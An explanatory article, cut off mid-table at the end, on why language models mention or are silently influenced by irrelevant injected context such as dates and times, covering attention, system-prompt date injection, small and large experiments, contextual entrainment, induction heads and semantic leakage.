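# Why language models mention the time and other appended information when it does not matter

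## What a chatbot is given to read besides the question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from a vast amount of text how text usually continues. The model reads more than the user's question, because the product built around it adds text such as the date, facts about the user from earlier chats, standing instructions and reminders. Much of this text is irrelevant to the question. Models sometimes mention it anyway, for instance by wishing a user good night after solving an arithmetic problem, and sometimes they answer differently because of it without giving any sign of the cause.

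### Tokens and the context

A language model handles text in tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its two models. A model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again to get the next token. Each run uses all the text before that token, including the answer so far.

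All the text that a model reads before it answers is its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the term as the set of tokens included when someone samples from a model, and counts among its parts the system instructions, descriptions of tools, outside data and the message history. The product assembles these afresh for each request. An invented request might contain the following, in this order:

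| Part | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the product | Rules on tone, formatting and refusals |
| Date | The product's software | "Today is Saturday, 5 December 2026" |
| User profile | The product's software, from settings or earlier chats | "The user is a nurse and owns a dog" |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model | A question about soup, and the reply |
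| New message | The user | "What is 17 × 24?" |
| Reminder | The product's software | A note to keep to the instructions in a long chat |

The model receives all of it as one continuous string, with special markers that show where each part begins and which role it belongs to. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, another downloadable family of models, lists four roles: system, user, assistant, and one for the output of tools. The user typically sees only the earlier turns and the new message.

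Injected context is information that the product adds automatically, such as the date, the profile or the reminder. Irrelevant context is anything in the context that should not affect the answer to the current question. For the multiplication above, this includes the dog, the soup and the date.

### Why a model cannot simply skip a line

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer a step named attention lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies every vector by three tables of numbers that it acquired in training, and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for what a token is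 looking for, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value for the content it passes on. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole step in one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one to a row, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. To follow a single token through the formula, take its query, multiply it entry by entry with the key of token $j$, add up the products and divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The result is a score $s_j$, which is high where query and key match. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

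$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In models that write text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so the output for each token depends only on that token and the tokens before it. The model produces the first token of its answer from the last position in the request, where the mask hides none of the request.

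Because $e^{s}$ is positive for every finite score, every token that the mask leaves readable gets a weight above zero. Suppose one token scores 5 and nine others score 0. The first gets about 94% of the weight, and the nine share the other 6%. With 999 others at 0, the first token's share falls to about 13%, although its score has not changed. Any added token lowers the weight of each token already there, a property that *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) sums up as "softmax always leaks". *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, the weights must spread out as the number of items grows. Anthropic describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes.

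This dilution matters most in very long contexts. A date takes up perhaps a dozen tokens among thousands, so it dilutes little. For such a short line, it matters more that softmax gives every token some weight, so a model must learn to ignore irrelevant text. Training has to make the queries and keys give such text low scores, or make the later layers discard what gets through. A model can learn this well. The larger of OpenAI's two models has 36 layers with 64 sets of queries in each, and what one set picks up doesn't have to affect the answer. The formula shows that the date is always available to the model, but this doesn't mean the model will mention it.

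Some designs loosen the rule that every token gets some weight. Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with α-entmax, a function that computes a threshold and gives zero weight to any token scoring below it. *DashAttention* (2026) analyses designs that select a fixed number of high-scoring tokens and apply softmax only to those. In the models that OpenAI describes, every second layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens, and each set of queries has an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, which lets it give almost no attention to any token. The window excludes tokens by distance alone, and the layers in between attend to the full context. With the other methods, which tokens get little or no weight still depends on scores that result from training.

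### The date in the prompt

A language model has no clock, and its training text ends at some date. If a user asks what day it is, or how long ago an election took place, the model can go only by its training text and its context, so products put the date into the context. Claude's website and mobile apps start every conversation with text that, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, is meant partly to supply up-to-date information "such as the current date". Adding the same kind of information to every conversation, whatever the question, is always-on injection.

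The simplest documented case is Llama 3.1. In Meta's sample request, the system message contains "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024", followed by a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. The user's question is "What is the capital of France?", which has nothing to do with either date. OpenAI's sample system message for its downloadable models also includes a knowledge cutoff (June 2024) and a current date (28 June 2025).

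Pairing the two dates makes sense because the model can use them to work out how stale its information is. But including the current date also makes experiments harder to repeat. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, chrisjcundy complained in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?* that the standard formatting function adds the current date to the system prompt, so the model's output depends on the day it is run.

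Anthropic has changed how its system prompts present the date, from a plain statement to part of an instruction on how to answer. In an older edition of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes this sentence near its beginning: "The current date is {{currentDateTime}}." Software fills in the field in braces for each conversation. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, has the same field in a passage about the limits of the model's knowledge. According to this passage, Claude answers as a well-informed person from June 2026 would "if talking to someone from {{currentDateTime}}" and "only mentions the cutoff when relevant".

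The same prompt also mentions preferences on tone and formatting that users can store, and six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may send to the model. Anthropic appends one of these, the "long_conversation_reminder", to the person's own message. Much of the trouble with stored facts about users comes from the memory feature, which is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026.

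Anthropic publishes these prompts, except those for its coding and office products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, as the blogger Simon Willison noted in September (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 was given the date in a hidden prompt that developers had to discover for themselves. Developers use the model through a programming interface, or API, and write their own system prompts, so they might expect to control everything it reads. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes sending the model only the words "current date" on 15 August 2025 and getting back "2025-08-15". When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in a French sentence, so his prompt had evidently not replaced the hidden one. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to output what appeared to be the hidden text, which began with the date. Willison could not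 confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate.

Six months later, the post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* described a developer's test of a scheduling program that had to run as if on a fixed day. The developer told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026. Three of them, including OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, gave that date. GPT-5-mini gave 12 February and explained that it was following the system message, which conflicted with the developer's instruction. This is consistent with how OpenAI trained its downloadable models, which rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. The date was relevant to the scheduling task, but the test still shows that a model may give an injected line more authority than anything the developer writes.

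### Three ways an irrelevant line can show

In the earlier example, a user asks "What is 17 × 24?" Suppose the product appends "It is 2:47 AM." The answer is 408 regardless of the time. Suppose also that the model would have replied only "408" without the extra line.

With the line about the time, the chatbot might reply, "408. It's very late, so do try to get some sleep!" This is an unneeded mention, an explicit reference in the answer to irrelevant context. Or it might reply that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. No reader would suspect that the time had affected this answer, and some would prefer it. But if the line about the time caused the extra working, it is a silent influence, meaning that irrelevant context has changed the content, length or style of an answer that does not mention it. The chatbot might also reply "799", which is 17 × 47, with the minutes from the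 clock in place of the 24. This is an outright error. It is also a silent influence, since the answer does not mention the time, but it needs a separate name because the harm is much more serious.

The three are detected in different ways. A reader can spot an unneeded mention in a single answer. To find silent influence, someone has to ask the same question many times with and without the line and compare the answers, because tokens are picked partly by chance and answers vary even when the context does not. An error is easy to see where the right answer is known, but showing that the added line caused it takes the same comparison.

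An early test posted by Willison (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. Over 477 answers for each month, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. But the test covered only one task, two months and a model long since superseded, and it does not explain why a December date would shorten answers. *Don't Tell AI What Time It Is* reports that timestamps in a prompt can also lower measured accuracy, mostly because extra words in the answer cause automatic scoring to fail, not because the model reasons worse.

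### What belongs in an answer

Calling a mention "unneeded" applies a standard, and the usual one comes from the philosopher of language H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice observes that talk is normally a cooperative effort with some accepted purpose, and derives from this a set of maxims that speakers expect each other to follow. The maxims of relation and quantity apply to injected context. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant." Under the maxims of quantity, a contribution should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares them with practical help. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects four, "rather than two or six", and someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book.

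Grice was unsure whether a rule against saying too much was needed, since extra details might only waste time and the maxim of relation might already exclude them. But he also thought surplus information could mislead hearers, who may assume there was some point in telling them. The same can happen with a chatbot. A user who asks for the product of two numbers and reads a remark about the late hour may wonder whether the company is tracking how late they stay up, when the model has only repeated a line that software attaches to every message.

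Under Grice's maxims, the same fact can be irrelevant at one point in a conversation and relevant at another. His example is an oven cloth, which is no help while a cake is being mixed but may be useful later. The time is useless for computing 17 × 24 but essential if the user asks which nearby restaurants are still open, and an answer to that question that ignored the time would break the first maxim of quantity. A product that adds the time to every conversation does so before anyone knows which kind of question will come, so the model has to judge whether it is relevant. (A clock that the model consults only on request avoids this but has a drawback of its own.) The instruction in the Fable 5.1 prompt to mention the knowledge cutoff only "when relevant" is in effect Grice's maxim of relation, and it likewise leaves relevance undefined. Grice found it "exceedingly difficult" to settle what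 counts as relevant and how that shifts during a conversation, and he put off these questions to a later work.

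## A stated hour in the prompt: a test of 10,000 calls

The time of day does not affect how often a letter occurs in a word, so a model that treats the time as irrelevant should count letters equally well at any stated hour. Kelvin Law tested this and reported the results in *Don't Tell AI What Time It Is*, a post with many examples from tax and auditing. Law appears to be the accounting professor of that name at Nanyang Business School in Singapore, whom NTU (2026) names as the moderator of a session on AI.

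Law wrote 20 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each with a single correct answer that a program could check. They covered arithmetic, letter counting and short logic puzzles. For letter counting, Law used words like "peripherally" and "counterintelligence" because the model might have learned the answers to famous questions, such as how many r's "strawberry" contains. Each prompt had 25 versions. One gave no time, and the other 24 each stated a different hour of the day in a line such as "It is currently 1:00 AM." Law sent every version 20 times, for a total of 10,000 calls.

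Adding a stated hour to the prompt lowered GPT-5.1's score from 85.2% to between 73% and 77%. Which hour it was made almost no difference, though Law had wondered whether 3 AM would make the answers "sleepy" and 9 AM would make them crisp.

### Correct answers that failed the scoring

Law's explanation is that "It is currently 2:00 PM" looks like the start of a conversation between people, so the model continues in that style. One of the prompts asks how many times the letter e appears in "nevertheless". Without a time in the prompt, the model replied "4", which is correct. With a time, it gave the same answer in a full sentence.

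Law scored by exact match, meaning that a program compares the whole reply with a stored answer. The reply "4" matches the stored "4" and passes. The full sentence does not match, so it fails, just as a reply of "5" would. A more lenient program could accept the sentence too by looking for the number inside it, but it could pick the wrong number. If the model had added that the word has 12 letters, a program that took the last number would read 12.

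In this example, the line about the time changes the reply's style without being mentioned, and a person would learn the same thing from either version. Law doesn't report whether any reply commented on the hour, as Claude has done when giving users bedtime advice they didn't ask for.

Law attributes most of the lost accuracy to format, but the post gives only an example, with no count of the failed replies that contained the right answer. Law offers the raw data on request, so anyone could settle the point by scoring the same replies more leniently. The answer affects one of Law's warnings, that a program classifying transactions for tax might be right 85% of the time in testing but only 75% in use, leading to under- and over-reporting. Such misreporting would follow if the model chose the wrong category. If it chose the right one but put it in a sentence, the company would have a parsing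 problem, which is easier to notice and fix. Law suggests adding an explicit instruction such as "Respond with only a number".

### What 20 prompts can show

Each prompt is worth 5 percentage points, so two prompts that went from always passing to always failing would lower the pass rate from 85% (17 prompts) to 75% (15 prompts). The published figure of 85.2% is consistent with 17 prompts always passing. It equals 341 of the 400 calls in a condition, and those 17 prompts would account for 340. Other combinations also add up to 341, and Law gives no results for individual prompts. The gap between the best and worst hours is smaller than the value of one prompt.

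The 20 repeats add much less than their number suggests, because Law ran the model at temperature 0. Temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice of each token is. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the software picks that token with a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. As $T$ approaches 0, the top-scoring token gets all the probability, so the same prompt tends to produce the same reply. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 with its reasoning mode off. They ran three sets of multiple-choice questions twice a day for a week, and the two scores for each set matched every time. Law doesn't mention the reasoning mode, but it is off by default (Willison, 2025, *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers*), so Law probably had it off too.

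A standard formula shows what repetition is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls, $m$ is the number of runs per prompt, $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent calls that would give as much information. Each of Law's conditions has $n = 400$ and $m = 20$. If the runs were independent, $\rho$ would be 0 and a score of 85% would have a standard error of just under 2 points, so a 10-point drop would be very unlikely to occur by chance. If all runs of a prompt gave the same result, $\rho$ would be 1 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be only 20, which gives a standard error of 8 points.

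Comparing the same prompts with and without the line makes better use of the data, but the result is still inconclusive if only two prompts changed. Two changes will go in the same direction half the time by chance. It would take six changes, all for the worse, to bring that probability below the usual 5% threshold. Testing 24 different hours doesn't help much, since all 24 conditions use the same prompts and almost the same sentence.

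The drop can still be real for Law's 20 prompts. When a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a different reply after a line is added is good evidence that the line caused the change. The drop for other prompts is uncertain and might be 1 point or 30.

### The missing neutral sentence

The post describes prompts with a stated hour and prompts without one, but none with an unrelated sentence of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of the time from the effect of putting any sentence before the question. Law's explanation suggests that another conversational opening would do just as much damage.

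Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that OpenAI gives GPT-5.1, like GPT-5, a date even when the developer's system prompt is empty. Law was therefore probably comparing a baseline prompt with a hidden date to a prompt with both a hidden date and a visible hour.

A better test would send several hundred prompts once each, in versions like these:

| Line before the question | What it tests |
|---|---|
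| None | The baseline |
| "It is currently 2:00 AM." | A stated hour |
| "It is currently raining in Oslo." | The same opening without a time |
| "The kitchen wall is pale green." | Any unrelated sentence |
| "Time: 02:00" | The hour as data, without the conversational wording |

The researcher would match the three full sentences for length in tokens, try several wordings of each, and score every reply both by exact match and by whether it contains the right answer. If the sentences about the rain and the wall lowered the exact-match score as much as the one about the hour, the time would have no special effect. If the bare "Time: 02:00" didn't lower the score, that would suggest the conversational wording caused the drop. And if the drop disappeared when replies only had to contain the right answer, Law would be right that the model could still answer correctly.

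### Larger studies of the date

No study of this design has tested the hour, but two studies from autumn 2026 used a similar design to test the date. They deserve more weight than Law's test because they vary only the date and cover more models and far more questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models a system prompt with the line "Current date:" followed by each day of 2024 in turn. None of the questions depended on the date. For the multiple-choice sets, they took the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the answer instead of having the model write a reply, so a chatty style could not affect the score.

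The date still affected scores, with an average gap of 2.5 points between a model's best and worst days. The gap reached 6 points, or 12 of 198 questions, for the larger of OpenAI's downloadable models on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. But these gaps compare the extremes of 366 days. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the standard deviation across the year was only about half a point. Six wordings of the system prompt produced the same amount of variation, and shuffling the answer options produced nearly as much.

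No date reliably raised or lowered scores. When the researchers compared two models on the same questions, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, which is what chance would produce. They also ran the multiple-choice questions with no date, and every score fell within the range of the dated ones. In Law's test, by contrast, the score without a time was well above all 24 others. The scoring may explain the difference, because multiple-choice questions gave the models no chance to lose points by writing a long reply. This supports Law's diagnosis only indirectly, because the two tests also used different models and added different lines to the prompt.

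The date had more effect when models wrote out their reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the gap between the best and worst days averaged nearly 8 points and reached 14. If the date changes an early word, the rest of the reasoning may lead to a different number. In the multiple-choice tests, the answers that changed were mostly ones to which the model gave a lower probability. The smaller Llama model gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to those that changed.

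*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) looked at individual questions, running six downloadable models on four benchmarks with nine realistic dates between 2024 and 2026. Between any two dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the overall score moved by 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Depending on the model, the wording differed in 38% to 81% of the final answers, and their lengths differed by 5% to 27% on average.

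One example of silent influence on content comes from a small Llama model that had to find the zeros of $x^2+1$ in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. With the date 10 February 2025, the model worked out that $1^2+1=2$, did not treat this as 0, and wrongly concluded that there were no zeros. With 12 February, it wrote $1^2+1=0$ and got the right answer.

The model probably did not use the meaning of the date. Moving the date by one day changed a median of 4.3% of answers. Changing the batch size, which is the number of prompts the computer processes together, changed 4.2%, and batch size affects answers only through tiny differences in rounding. When two continuations are almost equally likely, any small disturbance can decide between them. Zahran and colleagues do not claim that the date disturbs a model more than other text would.

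They also used a search program to find the dates, in any year, that changed the output most. With the date 17 January 3846, the larger of their two Llama models lost 36.5 points on MMLU, mostly because it refused to answer. The smaller one, given the date 1 July 1963 and asked to comment on a quotation without using commas, began by objecting that this "is not a valid date". It then commented as asked, but the objection contained commas, so the unneeded mention alone caused the failure. The clash between these dates and the December 2023 knowledge cutoff in Llama's template seems to contribute, since changing the stated cutoff to 1900 removed most of the smaller model's losses. No product would insert such dates on purpose, and none of the realistic dates caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

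Models can also give too little weight to a date that matters. *ViAdminShift* (2026) covers Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many wards into others. When the system prompt gave a date after the reform, nine of 12 models with reasoning off gave only the old answer in 41% to 99% of cases. Putting the date in the question worked better.

### Shorter answers in December

The idea that a date might meaningfully change a model's behaviour goes back to late 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

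Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, ran the test of GPT-4 Turbo with May and December dates that Willison posted at the time. Lynch compared the two sets of answer lengths with a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, and got a p-value below 0.00000023. Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths do not follow the bell curve that the t-test assumes. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo ran a more suitable test and found no difference.

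The objection about the bell curve is fairly weak, because a t-test with 477 answers for each month still works when the data are quite irregular. The failure to reproduce the result is a stronger objection. Science Times (2023) quotes an update from Arawjo, "Still can't reproduce at N=240." Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so if Arawjo had 240 answers for each month, a difference as large as Lynch's would have shown up about 95% of the time. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes another attempt that did not reach significance (p ≈ 0.089), but TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions an independent reproduction. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed, but that the difference was so small it could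 "well just be due to chance".

The 2026 studies show that almost any two dates can produce different text, so even a real gap between May and December on one task would not be evidence of a winter slowdown. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no consistent trend in accuracy over the year. Zahran and colleagues came closest to finding a seasonal effect, with January dates shifting the smaller Llama model's output five times as much as a typical date, and December dates twice as much. These months lie on either side of the cutoff in Llama's template, which might explain the pattern. But the researchers measured every shift against a July date, and January is the month farthest from July, so they could not tell whether the cutoff or the distance from July was the right explanation.

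## Why words in the prompt reappear in the answer

A word that appears in the context becomes more likely to appear in the answer, even if it is unrelated to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025). They measured it one token at a time, which makes the cause easier to trace than in whole replies like those in Law's test.

### One stray word before a question

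Niu and colleagues built questions from 15 kinds of simple fact, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit, and worded each so that the next token should be the answer. For example, "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" should be followed by "orange". They then put a short context before each question and recorded how the model's logits changed. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The table gives an example of each kind of context, with averages over all the questions for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

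| Context before the question | Rise in the logit of the word it introduces | That word's probability | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related: "On the inside, bananas are white." | 4.1 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 4.9 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random: "Promotion" | 4.0 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The random word is the most telling case because the probability of such words rose about tenfold, even though no fact or theme connects "Promotion" with mangoes. Niu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, two Llama 2 models and the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions.

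Meaning still affects the size of the effect. A false statement, such as "On the inside, bananas are green", raised the logit of a word it contained more than a true statement did. A related sentence can also help the model answer correctly. Llama's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian they shifted to "Spanish" and similar words.

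The stray word rarely becomes the answer, because its probability starts so low. If a token has probability $p$ and its logit rises by $\Delta$ while all other logits stay the same, its new probability is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

| Probability before | After a rise of 1 | After a rise of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 20% | 40% | 93% |

The same rise is negligible for a word that had almost no chance and decisive for one that was already plausible. "AM" is therefore unlikely to turn up in the middle of a multiplication, but it could easily follow once the model has begun a sentence about the time. (The formula gives larger increases than Niu and colleagues measured, partly because the context also changes the logits of other tokens.)

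### Switching off the heads responsible

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

To find the heads behind entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave every head a switch that could set its output to zero. There are too many combinations to try one by one, so they used gradient descent, the method used to train the model, to adjust all the switches together. They searched for settings that lowered the stray word's logit relative to the correct answer's, with a penalty to keep the number of heads involved small. They did this separately for each kind of fact and tested the result on examples not used in the search.

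For capital cities, the search found 36 heads. In one example, the context gave Moscow as Germany's capital, and the question was about Nigeria's. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely tokens. With the 36 heads switched off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, the context raised the stray word's logit by 4.2, and switching off the heads cut this increase to 0.1.

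With these heads on, the correct capital still ranked first on average, even after a misleading context. The experiment therefore shows that the heads push the model towards the stray word, but not that switching them off would correct many wrong answers.

The model kept most of its other abilities. It could still do arithmetic, and its scores on correcting spelling and translating words from a few examples fell by 3 points at most. It still recalled most other kinds of fact. The clearest loss was in naming the continent a landmark is on. The correct answer was among the top ten tokens 97% of the time before and 83% after.

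Entrainment doesn't have a fixed location in the model. For other kinds of fact, the search found different sets of 30 to 110 heads. Even when Niu and colleagues repeated the search for capitals five times, any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads. Many different sets can apparently suppress the effect, so there is no single part a developer could remove.

### Induction heads: copying what came next last time

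Researchers know more about how another copying mechanism works. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention heads, in different layers, that together complete a pattern already present in the context. The head in the later layer is the induction head. Take the string "Dora Finch met Dora", with each word as one token. Following the account in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the circuit works like this:

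1. In the earlier layer, a head at "Finch" attends to the token just before it and adds information about that token, "Dora", to the vector for "Finch".
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Dora" has a query that matches tokens that came after "Dora". The key for "Finch" now fits this query, so "Finch" gets most of the attention weight.
3. The head passes on the value for "Finch", which raises the logit of "Finch" as the next token.

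The circuit needs two layers because, at the start, nothing in the vector for "Finch" connects it with "Dora".

An induction head acts only when a token from earlier in the context appears again. If the prompt contains "It is 2:47 AM" and the model answers "408", the head would not help bring the time into the answer. But if the model began a sentence with "It is", the head could make "2:47" more likely to come next. Contextual entrainment does not require a repeated token, which is one reason Niu and colleagues treat it as a separate phenomenon.

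*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small models examined. Switching off the strongest one clearly reduced copying in three of them but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the non-attention part of the same layer did at least comparable damage, so the heads don't do the copying alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models but the principle is the same. Models also have heads that suppress copying, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes, so whether a word reappears depends on the balance between the two kinds of heads.

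### Yellow and the school bus

Context can also affect an answer when the model copies no words from it. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), Gonen, Blevins and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a" and got "school bus driver". In other completions, a man who likes koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food, and a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle. When a user asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, the model suggested blueberry pancakes. Gonen and colleagues call this semantic leakage, meaning that an answer is more closely related to an irrelevant word in the prompt than it should be.

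The researchers tested 13 OpenAI and Llama models on 109 prompts of this kind. For each prompt they also ran a control without the irrelevant idea, such as "He works as a" on its own. They then used software to measure which of the two answers was closer in meaning to that idea, in this case yellow. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the answer to the full prompt was closer, with ties counting as half. Without leakage it would be 50%. The models' average Leak-Rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and similarity measure. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also judged answers from the largest Llama 3 model. Their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, slightly below the software's 71% to 77%.

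GPT-4o got a Leak-Rate of 77% on one of the measures, which corresponds to leaks in 54% of its answers, not 77%, if the rest fall evenly on either side. When a share $f$ of the answers leaks, the rate under that assumption is $f+(1-f)/2$. The measure also counts a slight shift in meaning the same as an absurd one.

A preference mentioned in the prompt can influence a model's answer even when it belongs to someone else. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The preference still leaked into the answers of all nine models they tried, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. The models therefore can't simply have been guessing what Michael is like from facts about him, as someone might guess a man's job knowing only that he likes yellow. That person has nothing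 else to go on and, by Grice's maxim of relation, might assume that the speaker mentioned the colour for a reason.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues found this effect in answers about people as well as food. They asked models for the likely gender of a person who had walked past a place such as a cosmetics store. When the context had stereotypically female associations, 35% of the answers were female, compared with 14% after a neutral context. Averaged across male and female associations, being near something had 73% as much effect as using it, for example by shopping at the store. This is silent influence from a detail that isn't about the person.

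Literal copying can't explain the school bus, since "yellow" doesn't appear in the answer. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a type of induction head that copies the meaning of whole words. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Heads that copy meaning might also let "yellow" influence the choice of a job, but Feucht and colleagues studied copying and translation, so the link to semantic leakage is only a conjecture.

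### What training rewards

Models learn mostly in pre-training, where they predict the next token of existing text. A word that has appeared once in a text is much more likely to appear there again, a property known as burstiness. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the word "burstiness" as an example, since it appears several times in that paper but not in most others.

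Suppose, for illustration, that a word occurs in only one article in 1,000 but makes up 1% of the words there. The chance that it comes next is about 0.001% before it has appeared and about 1% afterward. To match this change, a model has to raise the word's logit by about 6.9, which is more than the increases Niu and colleagues measured for stray words. On this account, entrainment occurs because models learn to raise the logits of words that have already appeared. This helps in ordinary text, where a word is usually there because it fits the subject, but not when a researcher or a product inserts one that doesn't.

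Several studies have tested the part of this explanation about learning from context and copying. In experiments with sequences of labelled images, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that models learned better from context and relied less on what they had memorised when similar items came in clusters. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often the first word of an earlier pair came up again and how reliably the same second word followed it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, and if the second word followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often the first word came up.

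Repetition in the training text therefore affects whether induction heads form. It is plausible that repetition also causes entrainment, which needs no repeated pair, and that learned associations between ideas cause semantic leakage. These experiments did not test either possibility.

Models also see irrelevant text in pre-training, but this is evidently not enough to teach them to ignore it. Developers commonly join unrelated documents end to end to fill a fixed length, with a marker between them, and let the model attend across the boundaries. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters trained with and without attention across documents. Models that could attend only within the current document did better on reading comprehension and, when trained on longer sequences, were also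 better at finding the one useful document among 30. Models that could attend across documents still gave roughly half their attention to an unrelated earlier document when they were 256 tokens into the next one.

After pre-training, developers fine-tune models on examples of instructions and good answers. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) explains that in general-purpose examples of this kind, the prompt contains only the instruction. A model trained mostly on such examples gets little practice at leaving an appended date or user profile out of its answer. This plausibly makes unneeded mentions more likely, but the content of the examples does not prove it, and companies rarely publish the data they use for their own chatbots. Rewarding models for using context may add to the effect.

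Fine-tuning can't be the origin of the problem, because models show it before they are tuned. An irrelevant sentence raised the stray word's logit by 4.9 in the Llama 3.1 model before instruction tuning and by 4.6 after it. For random words the rise was 4.0 before and 4.3 after. However, Gonen and colleagues found more semantic leakage in the instruction-tuned Llama models than in the corresponding untuned ones. They suggest, but had not tested, that tuning favours answers that seem less generic and more informative, and that answers which leak tend to seem that way.

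### Larger and newer models

Larger models resist some kinds of context better than smaller models do, and other kinds worse. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the entrainment experiment on Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models of different sizes. The false statements it used gave a wrong answer to the question itself.

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Average logit rise, 111 million parameters | Average logit rise, 13 billion parameters |
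|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.7 | 2.3 |
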